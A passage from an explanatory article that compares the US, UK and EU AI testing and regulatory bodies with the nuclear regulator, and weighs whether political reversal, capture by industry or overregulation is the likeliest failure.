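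The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also funds AI projects. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has a law to enforce, the AI Act.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Commerce Department | Technology ministry | European Commission |
| Access to models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | The Commission can demand it |
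| Power over an unsafe model | None of its own | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer |

None of the three has commissioners with fixed terms, so all are formally less independent than the NRC. The AI Office has the strongest powers, but the politicians who run the Commission must also consider Europe's own AI companies and trade with the United States.

### Which failure is likeliest for AI?

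In the United States, a new administration has already reversed some AI regulation. Trump revoked Biden's rule on reporting large training runs on his first day back in office, and Lutnick changed the purpose of the testing centre with a press release. Weakening the NRC has been slower because it has a founding statute and must consult the public on most new rules. A government that believes it is in a race with China has a stronger reason to loosen rules on AI than on the reactors that power it.

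If a testing body survives, the bigger danger is that it comes to depend on the industry. Ordinary American civil service pay is capped at just under $200,000 a year, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Anthropic has offered research engineers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Testers may therefore leave for the companies they assess, or avoid offending a future employer. High pay also draws NRC staff to reactor companies, but NRC inspectors can still enter any plant.

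The British and American testers can't do that. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the British institute access to models before release, despite promises at a summit five months earlier. Access improved, and that autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company that dislikes a report can still refuse to share its next model. Officials who can't run their own tests have to rely on the developer's, much as Japanese officials relied on utilities to explain why a long power failure was not worth preparing for.

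Excessive regulation seems the least likely failure for now, since no American or British law requires a licence for a frontier model. It is already possible in the EU, where Meta withheld some new models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, though it was mainly concerned about privacy law. A serious accident could also lead to hurried rules elsewhere, as the one at Three Mile Island did. Large companies could probably afford to comply, but small ones might have to give up. Like the NRC, an AI regulator would get little blame for useful products that never appeared.
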